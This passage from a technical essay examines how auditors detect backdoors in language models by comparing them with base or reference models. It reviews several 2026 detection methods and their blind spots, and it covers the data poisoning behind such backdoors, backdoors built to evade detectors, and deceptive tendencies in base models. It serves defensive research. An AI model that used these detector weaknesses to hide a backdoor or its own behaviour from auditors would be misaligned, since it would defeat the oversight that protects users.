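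If the backdoor survives intact, the base and chat models respond to the trigger in the same way, so the diff is empty even on text that contains it. Comparing the chat model with a clean reference model would reveal the difference on that text. Without the trigger, all three models behave normally, so replacing the reference helps only if the auditor can also find the trigger or the backdoor has left some other trace.

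The second, less sinister way is through web text collected since late 2022, which contains conversations with chatbots. A base model trained on them may learn how an assistant talks before any post-training. The layer-stitching experiment on Gemma, which replaced some of the base model's layers with chat layers, suggests something like this, because partly converted models generated replies identifying themselves as ChatGPT. With half of the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct style.

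The researchers tentatively suggest that the chat layers represented "I am a chatbot", and the remaining base layers turned this into the name of the chatbot learned about in pretraining. This is good evidence that the base model associated chatbots with ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that the data contained transcripts, because news articles about ChatGPT could have taught the same association. If there were transcripts, the base model may also have learned other habits from them, such as flattery. The new name, Gemma, would then appear in a diff, but the flattery would not.

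A base model can also learn unwanted tendencies from ordinary writing, in which people flatter, threaten and lie. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent in a dictionary trained on a base model's activations. In Anthropic's test on transcripts of misbehaviour, the base model of Claude Mythos Preview was deceptive slightly more often than the final model. Every developer trains on human writing, so there may be no clean model to compare against for these tendencies.

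### Detection methods and the references they need

Several papers from 2026 test ways to find backdoors, and they differ in how clean a reference model the auditor must have. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) requires the true base model and assumes it is harmless. Its strongest method starts from the main output directions of the weight difference, as Zhong and Raghunathan's did, and turns each one into a ranked list of words.

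The logit lens does this as if the direction came from the last layer, but later layers may rotate it first. Suppose the output direction for "chair" is (1, 0) and the one for "whale" is (0, 1). If a middle layer writes (1, 0) and the later layers turn it by 90 degrees, the logit lens gives "chair" while the model is actually more likely to write "whale". The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix J that describes the average effect of the later layers:

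word scores = W_U norm(J u)

Here u is the direction, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that turns activations into word scores. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, some in several versions, for a total of 12 cases. In 11 of them, the J++-lens ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the logit lens ranked a whale-related word 28th, while the J++-lens ranked it first. The researchers had to choose the target words in advance, so these ranks are not detection rates. Each type of method also missed some backdoors designed to evade it, so the researchers recommend comparing weights together with activations or outputs.

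They also trained a useful control for each backdoor, a second model given the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. On most of the controls, no method ranked the target words highly. The exception was a backdoor that switched off refusals. Refusal words also ranked near the top in its controls, and in the version trained with a small adapter they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. An auditor would have learned only that training had affected refusals, as nearly all chat tuning does.

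Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, need a clean model but not necessarily the suspect's parent. Their test relies on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The auditor gives both models the same artificial test backdoor to learn and compares their losses, L, at the start of training. The suspect is flagged if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. With τ = 0.5, a clean loss of 3.0 and a suspect loss of 2.2, the gap is 0.8 and the test raises an alarm. If the "clean" model secretly had a backdoor too and its loss was 2.3, the gap would be 0.1 and the suspect would pass. (The figures are invented.) This is the cancellation problem again, in a test that never looks for the fault itself.

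The evidence for the test is thin. Rachapudi and colleagues show the gap on one Llama model with a billion parameters, where the gap was about the same whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine. They give no detection or false-positive rate. The suspect had learned its backdoors from one half of the probe data, and the new backdoor came from the other half, so the suspect may have started with a lower loss partly because the material was familiar. A control fine-tuned on similar but harmless data would have helped check this.

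The same paper has better evidence for removing backdoors, which does not require a clean model. In three larger models, training on unrelated questions and then unlearning them reduced the success rate of triggered attacks from more than 93% to less than 1%. An auditor without a clean reference could try comparing the suspect model with its cleaned copy, but the diff would also include everything else the cleaning changed.

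*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a test that needs no reference model. The test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data and may set off the backdoor. The auditor needs only ordinary access to the model and a way to recognise a malicious answer.

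Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on six backdoored models and their clean versions. The test found a backdoor in five of the six backdoored models, and from 23 of the 120 pairs of prompt and backdoored model (19.2%). Ten of those detections came from one model and none from another, so more prompts won't necessarily help with the hard cases. If every model instead had the same 19.2% chance of detection per prompt and the prompts were independent, 20 prompts would catch a backdoored model 98.6% of the time.

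The test produced two false positives in the 120 clean combinations (1.7%), both from the clean Llama model, which had mentioned surveillance cameras in one answer and invented a science-fiction story in another. Its backdoored version produced only one alarm. Counted by model, the test flagged one clean model in six. Six models are far too few for a reliable rate, but if one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor and these rates held, about 95% of the flagged models would be clean. Stopping after four steps removed the false positives without losing any of the five models. The researchers assessed this cut-off on the same conversations, so it still needs a test on new models.

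The larger problem is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so drift towards that data is likely to reach them. If 200 answers were instead drawn in proportion from the pretraining data of the 13-billion-parameter model, the chance that any came from one of its 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.03%.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also work without a trusted reference, but their auditor must know which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method is a look-up that adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, it ranked the true trigger first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

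The researchers had put the true trigger in the candidate pool, so these figures measure how well the method recognises a trigger. An auditor would have to find the trigger first. Checking 24,000 single tokens takes about 3.6 million answers, and those tokens can form 576 million two-token candidates. However, a candidate similar to the true trigger can be enough. In one model whose trigger was based on phrases for Joe Biden, the names of other American presidents also set off the behaviour.

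Some high-ranking candidates were ordinary jailbreaks. On one model, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier give the wrong answer, so the trigger's first place there meant nothing. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

for each candidate c, where σ₁ measures how strongly small changes in the input alter the way a behaviour such as refusal depends on the model's weights. Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and nearly none of the triggers. They also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which shifted by up to 10 points. But they measured that shift against a matched clean model, so this check brings back the need for a reference.

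| Method | Reference needed | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens reading | true base, assumed harmless | target word in top ten in 11 of 12 cases | no rate |
| BackFlush | a clean model | loss gap on one small model | no rate |
| Self-feeding | none | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 clean models |
| ToxScreen look-up | none | trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | no rate |

All four studies fine-tuned the backdoor into an existing model as the last step. ToxScreen and BackFlush added theirs to models that were already instruction-tuned, so the backdoors had not been through broad post-training. None of the methods has a detection rate for a fault that was in the base model and survived all of post-training. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their method to get worse when the poisoned data is a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, because the main directions would then mostly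 describe the legitimate part.

### Several imperfect references

If no single reference is trustworthy, an auditor could use several from different developers and look for differences that recur. Nobody has tested this on a compromised base model, so the only support for it is arithmetic. In the flattery example, suppose two unrelated models flatter in 1% and 2% of answers. The examined model then differs from them by 30 and 29 points, but from its own base by only one point. It takes all three comparisons to suggest that the fault was already in the base.

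Each unrelated model also brings its own peculiarities into the diff, as any proxy does. Suppose a reference has a 20% chance of sharing the fault and so hiding it. Suppose also that any given harmless trait has a 30% chance of looking suspicious because that particular reference is unusual. If these chances are independent, three references give the following results:

| The auditor investigates a difference if it appears against | Fault investigated | Harmless trait investigated |
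|---|---|---|
| a single reference | 80% | 30% |
| any of three | 99% | 66% |
| at least two of three | 90% | 22% |
| all three | 51% | 3% |

Requiring two of three references is better on both counts than using a single reference. Requiring all three gives a much shorter list but misses half the faults, because one contaminated reference is enough to hide a fault. For a broad update with thousands of harmless differences, even 22% of them may be too many to read.

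The gain from using several references depends on their failing independently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of sharing the fault, but 15% of the time common training data gives the fault to all of them. Investigating whenever the model differs from any of three references would then miss the fault about 15% of the time, instead of 0.8% if they failed independently, and adding more references would not bring the miss rate below 15%.

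Developers share a lot of data, since most pretrain on the public web. Two models' training data can therefore overlap even when a lineage test confirms that they started from separate weights. If, as the poisoning result suggests, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, the same few hundred web pages could affect models of very different sizes from several companies. A crosscoder trained across model families would probably represent the resulting fault in its shared latents.

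It therefore makes sense to choose reference models by how their training data differs. To check for habits copied from chatbot transcripts, an auditor could use a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release, such as Pythia, whose training text, the Pile, dates from 2020. Pythia is much weaker than current models, so the auditor should use it to check a specific suspicion, such as flattery, rather than to produce a full list of differences.

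References can also agree on a difference that is harmless. If only one developer trains its model to use tables, every reference will differ from that model on tables, and the 22% in the example excludes such cases. Recurring differences show what is unusual about the examined model, but the auditor still has to decide whether it is harmful.

More reference models are unlikely to help much with tendencies learned from ordinary human writing, because those models will tend to share them. An auditor can instead decide in advance how often a behaviour is acceptable and measure the chat model against that limit. If the limit were 5%, a chat model that flattered in 31% of its answers would fail, even if every available model flattered just as often. But the auditor can set such a limit only for a behaviour that somebody has already thought to measure.
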